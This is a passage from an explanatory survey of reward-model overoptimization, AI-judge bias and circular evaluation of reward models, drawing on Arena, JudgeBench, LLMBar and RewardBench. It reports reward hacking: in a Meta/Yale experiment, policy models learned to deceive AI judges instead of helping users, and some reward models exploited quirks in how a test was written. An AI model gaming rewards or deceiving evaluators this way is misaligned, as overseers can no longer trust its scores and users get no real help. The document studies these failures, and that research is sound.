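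This is a case of overoptimization, also called reward hacking, which appeared in the AlpacaFarm experiments with human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* without paying for large numbers of human labels. They used one large "gold" reward model to stand in for human labelers, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimized policy models against the smaller ones. The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

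For best-of-N selection, they found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly the curve bends downward. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, the score followed a similar curve, with βd replaced by β log d. Larger reward models and more training labels generally improved the gold score.

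This result supports the critics less directly than it may seem to. The gold model supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so the evaluation was circular by design, yet the scores still showed the decline. Using the same model as labeler and judge can therefore show that a reward model has copied it badly. But Gao and colleagues note that their setup can't detect another source of overoptimization, the gap between the labels and what people want. When GPT-4 is both labeler and judge, this is the gap between GPT-4's verdicts and good human judgment.

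Here too, random errors do less harm than systematic ones. Gao and colleagues show that if a score equals true quality plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for the score still raises true quality, but by less than the score suggests. If the noise had a quarter of the variance of true quality, each point gained on the judge's scale would bring 0.8 points of real improvement (1 / 1.25). True quality can fall only if the errors have some structure, such as a preference for length even after extra length stops being useful.

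*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same rise and fall in DPO and related methods, which have no separate reward model. It used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposes combining several reward models as a remedy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied the effect of more data, using up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more labels make further optimization safe, but with sharply diminishing returns.

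Both remedies make the reward model match its labeler's judgments more closely. If the labeler was an AI judge with systematic mistakes, several reward models trained on its labels will tend to share those mistakes, and a larger dataset will reinforce them. Aouad and colleagues measured success by the labeling model's own score and left tests with human preferences to future work.

An experiment at Meta and Yale shows how a shared judge can inflate scores. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained smaller judges on verdicts from a gold judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. They then trained policy models against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score the results. When the smaller judges gave scores without reasoning first, the policy models ended up severely hacking the reward, and the gold judge's scores revealed it.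 When the smaller judges had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, the policy models earned high scores from the gold judge too. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that these models had learned to deceive AI judges instead of helping the user. The most successful of them also scored well with GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model.

The smaller judges' accuracy did little to predict the results of training. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge, a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 and an 8-billion-parameter judge with reasoning scored 89.3, yet the policy models trained with them were very different. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) similarly reports only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the policy model trained with it. A few points of inflation on an accuracy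 test could therefore be followed by a serious failure after training, or by none.

### The facts that would settle the disagreement

Defenders and critics can both accept the formula. They disagree about how large e and c are in practice, how much of e is the judge's fault, and what happens after optimization. Three factual questions separate them:

- **Do AI-labeled reward models gain extra on AI-labeled test items?** If they copy the judge's mistakes, their advantage over human-labeled models should be larger on those items than on comparable items with human labels. If they have mainly learned good judgment, the advantage should be about the same on both.
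- **Do judges favor models trained on their preferences?** If they do, a judge should rate those models' answers higher than people or unrelated judges rate the same answers, and by a wider margin than it does for other models.
- **Do high scores carry over to human votes?** A reward model with an inflated score may still produce a policy model that people like, as Google's experiments with PaLM 2 labels suggest. The critics' case is strongest if gains on AI-judged benchmarks shrink or disappear when people compare the answers.

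## The view that human votes are a flawed yardstick too

Under the formula e(2c − 1), every disagreement between the judge and people counts as the judge's mistake. Some researchers reject this assumption, arguing that crowdworkers and website visitors are inconsistent, favor long and well-formatted answers, and often can't tell whether a difficult answer is correct. In their view, replacing GPT-4's verdicts with human votes exchanges one bias for another.

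Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *JudgeBench* that human votes are less reliable when answers are difficult to check. Most people can see whether an answer does what the prompt asked, but checking a proof or a piece of code takes expertise and time. Crowdworkers in a hurry may choose whichever answer sounds more plausible or is longer. Feng and colleagues found that twenty graduate-level researchers needed an average of 10.4 minutes to carefully compare two answers from the same model, and a visitor to a voting website probably spends far less. In Feng and colleagues' consistency test, human raters were inconsistent on 33% of pairs in complex tasks, while the best AI judges were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult pairs.

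### How disagreement limits the highest possible score

In *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) point to low agreement between human labelers (66% in AlpacaFarm and 63% in MT-Bench) and compare both figures with the 50% expected from guessing. This comparison makes human agreement in MT-Bench look too low, because the 63% includes ties. Without ties, agreement was 81%.

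Disagreement still limits the score that even a perfect reward model can reach. Suppose that every pair has one better answer and that each labeler independently picks it with probability q. Two labelers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is

A = q² + (1 − q)²

which gives

q = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Suppose two labelers agree 66% of the time. If they are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, each picks the better answer about 78% of the time. A reward model that always picked the better answer would therefore match a single labeler only about 78% of the time.

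That calculation spreads the disagreement evenly over all pairs. At the other extreme, people are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. An agreement rate of 66% then means they are unanimous on 32% of pairs and split on 68%. The best possible reward model gets all of the first group and half of the second right, or 66% in total. The true ceiling lies between the two extremes.

| Agreement between two labelers | Ceiling if people are unanimous or evenly split | Ceiling if disagreement is evenly spread |
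|---|---|---|
| 66% | 66% | 78% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |
| 94% | 94% | 97% |

Collecting more labels per pair helps only if one answer is better than the other. AlpacaFarm's 66% is the rate at which one crowdworker agreed with the majority of three others. If disagreement is equally likely on every pair, q is 74%, and using the majority of three as the gold label raises the ceiling to 83%. If people are evenly split because their tastes differ, a majority of three is still equally likely to favor either answer.

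UltraRM's score of 71% on human-labeled pairs could therefore mean that it is nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on how often the labelers agreed.

### What sways arena voters

Random disagreement averages out over many votes, but a taste that most voters share does not. The research group that founded Chatbot Arena estimated the effect of such tastes in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Arena normally ranks models with the Bradley-Terry formula, the same one that reward models are trained with, and gives each model a single strength score. The group's method, style control, adds terms for differences in style:

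P(A beats B) = σ(strength of A − strength of B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The four z values measure how the two answers differ in length, headers, bold text and lists. For length, z is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B), standardized. A 40-token answer therefore counts as much longer than a 20-token one, while answers of 500 and 520 tokens count as nearly equal. The regression estimates the strengths and the γ values together from the votes. Ranking the models by strength alone estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

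Length had by far the largest effect, with a γ of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. Between two equally strong models, an advantage of one standard deviation in length raises the chance of winning from 50% to 56%. Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Tone affects votes too. Arena later used a Gemini model to classify the tone of answers and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. In 2026 it began collecting votes partway through ordinary chats. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that these voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies, and that the ranking now corrects for both.

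Voters on Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, show similar tastes. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analyzed about 127,000 of its votes on 116 models. With the other measured features held constant, the odds of winning were 11% higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text, 17% higher with the same increase in vocabulary variety, and 8% higher with the same increase in length. Controlling for all the measured features moved 36 models by at least ten places in the ranking.

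None of this proves that the voters were wrong. A longer answer may win because it is more complete. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Style control would then remove some of the credit for real quality along with the bias. Zilinskas and colleagues compared their adjusted rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjustment made the rankings a better measure of ability. They recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

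### Private testing and unequal sampling

The way developers use the site can also distort its rankings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. Most of the team worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

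Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result even if the versions are identical. To show this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. Arena correctly replied that the difference was ordinary noise, since each score was uncertain by about 20 points either way, but this noise is what allows selection to inflate scores. With that much uncertainty, publishing the higher of two scores adds about 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 adds a little over 20. On Arena's scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

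Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests larger gains, but the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects the bias to disappear as new votes arrive.

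Arena also argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. That defense is weaker if the winning version has a more appealing style rather than better content. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on the public leaderboard that Arena described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). Meta released a different version for download, and the leaderboard version dropped in the ranking when Arena controlled for style and tone.

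The paper's other main complaint is unequal sampling. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in as many as 34% of comparisons, while no model from the startup Reka exceeded 3.3%. Arena answers that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that open models had a 40.9% share, not the 8.8% it attributes to the paper. Much of that dispute is about definitions, because the paper counts models with downloadable weights (29.7% of the data) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%), for a total of 38.6%.

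More comparisons give a developer more user prompts to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated the benefit by increasing the share of arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, which raised its win rate on Arena-Hard from 23.5% to 49.9%. But as Arena pointed out, an AI judge scores Arena-Hard, so the experiment can't show that voters would have noticed any improvement.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it revised the weighting that corrects for some models appearing more often than others. In September 2025 it started removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns and marking the scores of privately tested models as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. It also publishes a list of retired models. But the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still let developers test several versions in private. Singh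 and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, but the rules require neither.

These problems affect leaderboards more than tests of reward models on individual votes, because private testing doesn't change which of two answers a visitor prefers. But they weaken one defense of AI judges, that their rankings correlate highly with Arena's. If Arena's ranking partly reflects style and selection, a high correlation with it is weaker evidence that the judges are accurate.

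### Tests with objective answers

Researchers who distrust votes propose gold labels that don't depend on taste. Tan and colleagues would judge an answer first on whether it follows the instruction, then on whether it is correct, and only then on style. If the question is "What is the capital of Spain?", the wrong answer "Barcelona" is better than "1+1=2", which is true but ignores the question.

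JudgeBench tests for correctness. Its developers had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each, then paired a correct answer with an incorrect one to the same question. Because the same model wrote both, style offers little clue to which is correct. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

Five leading reward models scored between 59% and 64% on these pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The best reward models had reached 97% on RewardBench's mathematics and coding pairs, possibly because some of that material was in their training data. AI judges that all used the same prompt ranged from 33% for Claude 3 Haiku to 81% for o3-mini, a model that reasons before answering, with GPT-4o at 57%. These scores date from 2024 and early 2025. The comparison favors the reward models because a judge sees each pair in both orders and gets no credit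 if its two verdicts conflict, which is how a score can fall below 50%. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't change its verdict.

A test with objective labels can still depend on a particular AI model. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the answers instead of GPT-4o, its own accuracy as a judge fell from 64% to 45%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 57% to 54%. A model has particular trouble spotting its own mistakes. A reward model trained on GPT-4o's labels might therefore score too low on JudgeBench, the opposite of the usual inflation.

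Zeng and colleagues built LLMBar, a benchmark of 419 answer pairs, to test whether a judge can recognize the one answer in each pair that follows the instruction. Expert raters agreed on 94% of the pairs. Feng and colleagues use no gold labels and score judges only on whether their verdicts are consistent. Across 13 models, these scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with accuracy on LLMBar's hardest pairs. But consistency doesn't guarantee quality, since a judge that always picked the longer answer would be perfectly consistent.

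These tests leave out much of what developers use reward models for, such as improving tone, creativity, tact and clarity, where there is no objectively correct answer. A reward model could identify every correct proof in JudgeBench and still be useless for choosing between two condolence letters. Zeng and colleagues reached 94% agreement partly by rewriting or discarding pairs in which neither answer was objectively better, but such pairs are common in ordinary chat.

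Zheng and colleagues created MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena because knowledge tests such as MMLU could not effectively distinguish chatbots from the untuned models that users liked far less. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. Objective tests can therefore show whether a reward model recognizes correct answers, but they can't replace a test of what people prefer.

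### Are human errors independent of the judge's?

Critics of circular evaluation can accept that human votes are noisy and still prefer them. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the judge that labeled the training data, those mistakes lower every good reward model's score without favoring the models trained on AI labels.

Suppose one reward model picks the better answer in 90% of pairs and another in 80%, and each human label is right 78% of the time. Measured against those labels, the models score about 72% and 67%. The gap shrinks from ten points to under six, and detecting it reliably takes more than three times as many pairs, but the better model still scores higher. Dubois and colleagues left AlpacaFarm's random noise out of the scoring because uniform noise doesn't change how models rank. But when one judge supplies both the training labels and the test, its errors can put the wrong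 model first.

The reply fails where voters and AI judges share a bias, and there is evidence that they do. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, both people (a measured bias of 12.9%) and AI judges (17.3%) favored longer answers. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both groups.

The evidence on formatting is mixed. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), two people chose the version with markdown formatting 57% of the time, which is compatible with no preference given only 30 pairs. Four of five AI judges chose it 17 to 40 percentage points more often, while the fifth, GPT-4o, was close to the human rate. The difference between human and AI judges also varies between settings. Maia Polo and colleagues found that AI judges rewarded length less than arena voters did.

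Some overlap is expected because developers train models on human preferences before using them as judges. Arena also shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models. If a developer trains on that data and its model later labels preference pairs, the labels may already reflect arena users' tastes. Agreement with arena votes would then be partly circular, even though people cast every vote.

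The inflation formula also applies here, with voters in place of the judge and careful experts in place of people. Suppose that in 10 of every 100 pairs, both the voters and the AI judge prefer a longer answer that experts would reject. A reward model trained on the judge's labels picks the longer answer in eight of those pairs, and one trained on expert labels picks it in three. If both models are right on 72 of the other 90 pairs, the AI-labeled model leads 80% to 75% when scored on votes but trails 74% to 79% when scored on expert verdicts.

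How much human votes favor an AI-labeled reward model depends on the model it is compared with. A reward model trained on crowdworkers' choices would probably have learned the same preference for longer answers, so votes could still compare the two fairly. The risk of an unfair comparison is greater when the other model learned from experts or from answers that a program checked. If longer answers really do serve users better, the AI-labeled model's lead reflects a real difference in quality.

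A test based on human votes can detect a judge's bias only where that bias differs from the voters' own. In MTalk-Bench, the judges' preference for length was 4.4 points stronger than the human one, and such a test could detect that excess. But it would count the 12.9 points of length preference that people and judges shared as good judgment.

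## Do AI-labeled reward models do better on test items that an AI labeled?

The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who compared their human-labeled reward model with its closest rival, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. NVIDIA's model scored 85.7% on the 456 harder chat questions in RewardBench, while Skywork's scored 91.4%. They broke the scores down by the category's six subsets and found nearly all of the gap in three whose gold labels they attribute to GPT-4.

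That attribution is correct for only one of the three, which has just 37 items. People set the labels in the other two. AI-labeled reward models may still have a small advantage on AI-labeled items, but better evidence from other experiments suggests it is about three percentage points, rather than the 11 to 19 suggested by NVIDIA's comparison.

### NVIDIA's comparison

The table shows both models' accuracy on each subset, with the lead also converted into a number of items.

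| Subset | Gold labels, according to Wang and colleagues | Items | NVIDIA's model | Skywork's model | Skywork's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar Natural | human | 100 | 95.0% | 96.0% | 1.0 points (1 item) |
| LLMBar Neighbor | human | 134 | 88.8% | 89.6% | 0.8 points (1 item) |
| LLMBar Manual | human | 46 | 76.1% | 78.3% | 2.2 points (1 item) |
| LLMBar GPTInst | GPT-4 | 92 | 87.0% | 97.8% | 10.8 points (10 items) |
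| LLMBar GPTOut | GPT-4 | 47 | 72.3% | 91.5% | 19.2 points (9 items) |
| MT-Bench Hard | GPT-4 | 37 | 75.7% | 86.5% | 10.8 points (4 items) |

Skywork's model got 26 more items right overall, 23 of them in the bottom three rows. Its leads on GPTInst and GPTOut are too large to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues blame the GPT-4-judged pairs in Skywork's training data and conclude that the two models are about equal after accounting for this bias.

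### How LLMBar's pairs got their labels

Five of the six subsets come from LLMBar, the instruction-following test by Zeng and colleagues. The Natural pairs come from older preference datasets. In the other four subsets, the right answer follows the instruction and the wrong one doesn't, but the wrong one tends to look more polished. These subsets differ mainly in how the wrong answer was produced:

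- For Neighbor, the researchers searched the same dataset for a similar instruction and used a good answer to that one.
- For GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote a similar but different instruction, and ChatGPT answered it. If the original asked for three ways to clean with vinegar, GPT-4 might ask for three ways to cook with it.
- For GPTOut, GPT-4 wrote an answer that looked good but was unhelpful or incorrect.
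- For Manual, the researchers constructed the pairs themselves.

GPT-4 therefore helped produce the wrong answers in GPTInst and GPTOut, but it didn't decide which answers were wrong. Each pair's label follows from how the pair was made, and the researchers checked every pair by hand. Two team members who hadn't curated the pairs then judged a sample of 60 from the four adversarial subsets and agreed on 57.

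GPT-4's scores confirm that its verdicts are not the gold labels. With a plain prompt, it scored 76.6% on both GPTInst and GPTOut, whereas a judge marked against its own verdicts would score close to 100%. A reward model that copied GPT-4 perfectly would also score about 77% on each. Skywork's model scored 97.8% and 91.5%, so copying GPT-4's verdicts would have lowered its scores. This holds even for the best of the nine prompts that Zeng and colleagues tried with GPT-4, which scored 89.7% and 79.8%.

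Wang and colleagues also write that LLMBar's developers noticed a tendency to favor models trained on GPT-4 data. In the LLMBar paper, Zeng and colleagues warn only that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage as a judge on GPTOut, because it wrote the wrong answers there, and they leave the question to future work. Their results show little sign of such an advantage, since GPT-4 did about as well on the handmade Manual pairs (75.0%) as on GPTOut.

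### The 37 items that GPT-4 did select

The MT-Bench Hard items fit NVIDIA's description much better. Lambert and colleagues made them by pairing answers that GPT-4 had rated 7 or 8 out of 10 with answers to the same questions that it had rated 5 or 6. They then checked the pairs by hand and threw out about 10% of the MT-Bench material, some of it for factual errors. They found that the hard pairs mostly differed in style, such as a short answer against a long one, and they kept GPT-4's preference as long as there was some reason for it. The human check removed clear mistakes but left GPT-4's preferences in place, so a reward model that had learned those preferences could score higher on these items.

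Skywork's model got 32 of these items right and NVIDIA's got 28. This four-item lead would be the strongest evidence that Skywork's model is better if it got every item right that NVIDIA's did, plus four more. Even then, if two equally good models differed on four items, one of them would get all four right by chance one time in eight.

A four-item gap on this subset, like the one between NVIDIA's model and Skywork's, means little, because RewardBench's own results for a single model differ by as much. Lambert and colleagues give UltraRM, the reward model trained largely on GPT-4's scores, 86.5% (32 items) in a summary table and 75.7% (28 items) in the full results.

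GPT-4's ratings also determined some pairs in RewardBench's easier chat category, where NVIDIA's model leads 97.5% to 95.8%. Of the 358 pairs, 68 match an answer GPT-4 rated high with one it rated low, and the other 290 match answers from models with very different win rates on AlpacaEval. NVIDIA's lead here doesn't count for much against its explanation, because people would rarely disagree with GPT-4 when it rated one answer 10 and the other 1, so a reward model would gain almost nothing by copying GPT-4's mistakes.

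GPT-4's labels could therefore account for at most four of the 26 items by which Skywork's model leads in the harder category.

### What Skywork's model learned from

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) lists who labeled each part of its training data, which has about 82,000 pairs. ArmoRM, another reward model, labeled 73% of them, and people labeled 17%. The human-labeled pairs include 7,221 from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset, so the Skywork and NVIDIA reward models learned partly from the same human judgments. The remaining 10% is OffsetBias, the dataset that Wang and colleagues point to. ArmoRM's labels could also reflect preferences in its own training data, which would add to GPT-4's influence if GPT-4 labeled any of that data.

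A second experiment by Liu and colleagues makes it unlikely that GPT-4's labels alone raised the score. They trained the same Gemma model on about 700,000 pairs, more than half of them labeled by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It scored 71.7% on the harder chat questions, almost 20 points below the version trained on the smaller dataset. A larger share of GPT labels therefore didn't guarantee a high score, though the two datasets also differ in many other ways.

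A better explanation is how OffsetBias was made. In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) built 8,504 pairs in which the worse answer looks better, to stop judges from preferring polished wrong answers. For 3,062 of the pairs, they adapted the GPTInst method. GPT-4 altered an instruction and answered the altered version. That answer became the rejected one, and a weaker answer to the original instruction became the chosen one. For the rest, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus wrote an answer with a deliberate flaw, such as a false statement or a missing part, much as GPT-4 had done for GPTOut. GPT-4 also checked that the flawed answers were wrong.

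GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer in 88% of these pairs. Training on them would teach a reward model to discount the polish of GPT-4's writing, which is almost the opposite of learning GPT-4's preferences. The pairs also trained Skywork's model on the same kind of trick that GPTInst tests.

Park and colleagues measured the effect on two AI judges they had fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B, one on 268,000 existing preference pairs and the other on the same pairs plus OffsetBias. The table shows the improvement alongside Skywork's lead over NVIDIA.

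| LLMBar subset | Without OffsetBias | With OffsetBias | Improvement | Skywork's lead over NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 81.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 points | 1.0 points |
| Neighbor | 64.2% | 81.0% | 16.8 points | 0.8 points |
| Manual | 57.6% | 71.7% | 14.1 points | 2.2 points |
| GPTInst | 73.4% | 91.8% | 18.4 points | 10.8 points |
| GPTOut | 59.6% | 60.6% | 1.0 points | 19.2 points |

The explanation fits GPTInst well, which shows the largest improvement. When Park and colleagues left out the pairs made with the adapted GPTInst method, accuracy fell from 81.4% to 67.2% on LLMBar but hardly changed on MT-Bench (80.5% to 80.1%). They attribute the drop to the similarity between those pairs and GPTInst.

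The OffsetBias explanation fits Neighbor and GPTOut less well. OffsetBias improved scores on Neighbor almost as much as on GPTInst, yet Skywork's model has no real lead on Neighbor. This may be because NVIDIA's model, more than twice as large, was already good at those pairs. GPTOut is harder to explain, because OffsetBias barely helped there, yet Skywork's lead is largest. A 27-billion-parameter reward model may learn more from the deliberately flawed answers than an 8-billion-parameter judge does, but these results can't show that. Retraining Skywork's model without the 8,504 OffsetBias pairs would test the explanation directly, and all the data is public.

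The training method also affects scores. Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from the same base model on the same human-annotated answers, changing the loss function and the starting point. The models' scores on the harder chat questions ranged from 78.5% to 85.7%. That 7.2-point spread is wider than the 5.7-point gap between NVIDIA's best model and Skywork's. Because models trained on the same labels can differ this much, comparing two models from different companies can't isolate the effect of who did the labeling.

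### Overlapping prompts

Skywork's training data was also contaminated with some of the test prompts, which is a separate problem from circularity. RewardBench's maintainers found that about 5,000 prompts in a part of the data written by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched prompts in the benchmark. They suspect that Meta had trained Llama on those prompts and that it reproduced them when asked to invent new ones.

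*MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*, by RewardBench lead Nathan Lambert, counts the test prompts in each subset that share at least seven consecutive words with a training prompt. Most of the 673 matches are in mathematics and code. In the harder chat category, 22 of the 280 items that Wang and colleagues describe as human-labeled match (8%), as do 19 of the 176 that they describe as GPT-4-labeled (11%). That difference is too small to explain why the lead is three items in one group and 23 in the other. Skywork's model leads by nine items on GPTOut, which has only two matching prompts. The training data also pairs the matching prompts with different answers, so having seen them helps a model less than having seen the test answers would.

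Liu and colleagues removed the matching prompts from that part of the data and retrained their models. On the harder chat questions, the 27-billion-parameter model fell from 91.4% to 89.9%, a loss of about seven items that still left it 19 items ahead of NVIDIA's. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 87.3% to 88.4%. Both models' overall RewardBench scores rose slightly, whereas one would expect them to fall if the overlap had been inflating them. The cleaned dataset still matched 460 test prompts, but removing those matches too barely changed the results.

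Searching for matching words can miss subtler ways of fitting a benchmark. Zhilin Wang, who led NVIDIA's comparison, returned to the problem in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (2025), after *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reported large gains on seven benchmarks, including the newly released *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). He noticed that the 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench end with an instruction to write the letter of the final answer five times in a row. Removing this instruction and the repeated letters doesn't change which answer is correct, but when Wang did so, the accuracy of the strongest new Skywork model fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points.

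JudgeBench takes its gold labels from an answer key, so a judge's preferences could not have caused the extra loss. The model had apparently adapted to a quirk in how the test was written. Wang competes with Skywork and calls his test imperfect, but its results, like those on GPTInst, support the view that a reward model can benefit from familiarity with how a test was constructed, regardless of who labeled it.

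### Reward models trained mostly on GPT-4's preferences

Skywork's model is an awkward test case because GPT-4 labeled so little of its training data. UltraRM and Starling-RM-34B depend much more on GPT-4, and Lambert and colleagues report their scores on the same six subsets. The table adds two reward models from the AlpacaFarm project, one trained on simulated annotators' labels and one on crowdworkers' labels, which Zeng and colleagues tested only on LLMBar. It also includes GPT-3.5 Turbo as a judge.

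| Model | MT-Bench Hard | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13b | 86.5% | 85.0% | 48.5% | 43.5% | 53.2% | 43.5% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 91.9% | 91.0% | 31.3% | 39.1% | 76.6% | 47.8% |
| AlpacaFarm, AI labels | not tested | 68.0% | 17.9% | 20.7% | 59.6% | 26.1% |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | not tested | 70.0% | 38.1% | 30.4% | 51.1% | 32.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | 67.6% | 82.5% | 14.9% | 34.8% | 60.6% | 32.6% |

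The results for UltraRM and Starling only partly fit the critics' case. Both models do very well on the items that GPT-4 selected and worse than guessing on Neighbor, which has human labels. But they also do worse than guessing on GPTInst, which Wang and colleagues count as GPT-4-labeled, and they do about as well on the human-checked Natural pairs as on the MT-Bench ones.

The low scores come largely from the way Zeng and colleagues chose the adversarial pairs. They showed each candidate pair to four ChatGPT-based judges in both orders, for eight verdicts, and kept only the pairs on which at least half the verdicts were wrong. Any model with a similar bias toward polished answers will score below 50% on these pairs, whatever the source of the bias. AlpacaFarm's reward model trained on human labels got only 37% of them right, so a low score alone is not evidence of circularity.

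Reward models trained on the same GPT-4 preferences can also differ widely. The chatbots Zephyr-7B-alpha and Zephyr-7B-beta were trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, which lets researchers use the chatbot itself as a reward model. They scored 66% and 71% on Neighbor, well above UltraRM's 48.5%, but only 36% and 27% on GPTInst. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project got all 37 MT-Bench Hard items right and none of the 93 in GPTOut and Manual. A model that simply favors longer or more polished answers could produce that result, so a model can score high on the MT-Bench items without having learned GPT-4's particular preferences.

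The two AlpacaFarm models offer better evidence, because they come from the same project and differ mainly in who labeled their training data. They score nearly the same on the Natural pairs, but of the 319 adversarial pairs, the AI-labeled model got 83 right (26%) and the human-labeled model 118 (37%). LLMBar's filter used judges from AlpacaFarm, whose simulated annotators had labeled the AI-labeled model's training data, so it selected pairs that judges much like that model's own labelers tended to get wrong. The AI-labeled model lost more points on these pairs than the human-labeled one did, and copying its labelers' mistakes would produce this pattern. The random noise that AlpacaFarm added to its simulated labels can't explain the 26% score, because noise alone would pull a score toward 50%, not below it.

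This result gives a rough estimate of c in the inflation formula, the share of disputed pairs on which a reward model picks the judge's answer. The ChatGPT judges were mostly wrong on the adversarial pairs, so a reward model that picks the wrong answer usually agrees with them. That puts c at about 0.74 for the AI-labeled model and 0.63 for the human-labeled one. If the same difference held for ordinary pairs, and the judge and people disagreed on 15% of them, a test labeled by the judge would shift the comparison by about 3.3 points in favor of the AI-labeled model (2 × 0.15 × 0.11). This is only an indication of the likely size, because ordinary pairs might behave differently and the AI-labeled model did better on GPTOut.

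### Two sets of labels for MT-Bench answers

MT-Bench allows a larger test because both people and GPT-4 compared its models' answers. Lambert and colleagues scored reward models against each set of judgments but left the results out of the RewardBench ranking, partly because they feared that some models had trained on the data. The table shows three reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences and three trained on human preferences.

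| Reward model | Source of training preferences | Accuracy against GPT-4 | Accuracy against people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | GPT-4 | 83.8% | 71.9% | 11.9 points |
| Starling-RM-7B | GPT-4 | 81.3% | 68.3% | 13.0 points |
| UltraRM-13b | GPT-4 and people | 72.9% | 66.4% | 6.5 points |
| SteamSHP-XL | people | 76.8% | 64.9% | 11.9 points |
| SteamSHP-large | people | 76.1% | 65.8% | 10.3 points |
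| OpenLLaMA 3B trained on Anthropic's HH-RLHF | people | 68.5% | 61.8% | 6.7 points |

SteamSHP-XL did not learn from GPT-4, yet it has the same 11.9-point difference as Starling-RM-34B, so the difference can't be taken as a measure of circularity. Almost every reward model in the full results matches GPT-4 more often than it matches people, probably because individual human votes are noisy and because removing GPT-4's ties takes many of the hardest comparisons out of the GPT-4 set.

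Circularity could explain only how much larger the difference is for AI-labeled models than for human-labeled ones. The difference averages 12.5 points for the two Starling models and 9.6 for the three human-labeled models, or about three points more for Starling. But it varies by up to five points among the human-labeled models, and it is smallest for UltraRM, despite GPT-4's large part in that model's training. The six models also have different sizes and base models, so the three points could easily have another cause.

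Park and colleagues' results avoid that last problem because they compare the same model before and after training. Llama 3 8B, used as a judge, matched people on 72.2% of MT-Bench comparisons and GPT-4 on 74.3%. Park and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the 268,000 existing preference pairs, which mix UltraFeedback's GPT-4 scores with several human-labeled datasets. Its agreement with people rose by 1.5 points and its agreement with GPT-4 by 4.8, or 3.3 points more. Adding OffsetBias then raised both by similar amounts (4.2 and 4.5 points), which is further evidence that this dataset didn't teach the model GPT-4's preferences.

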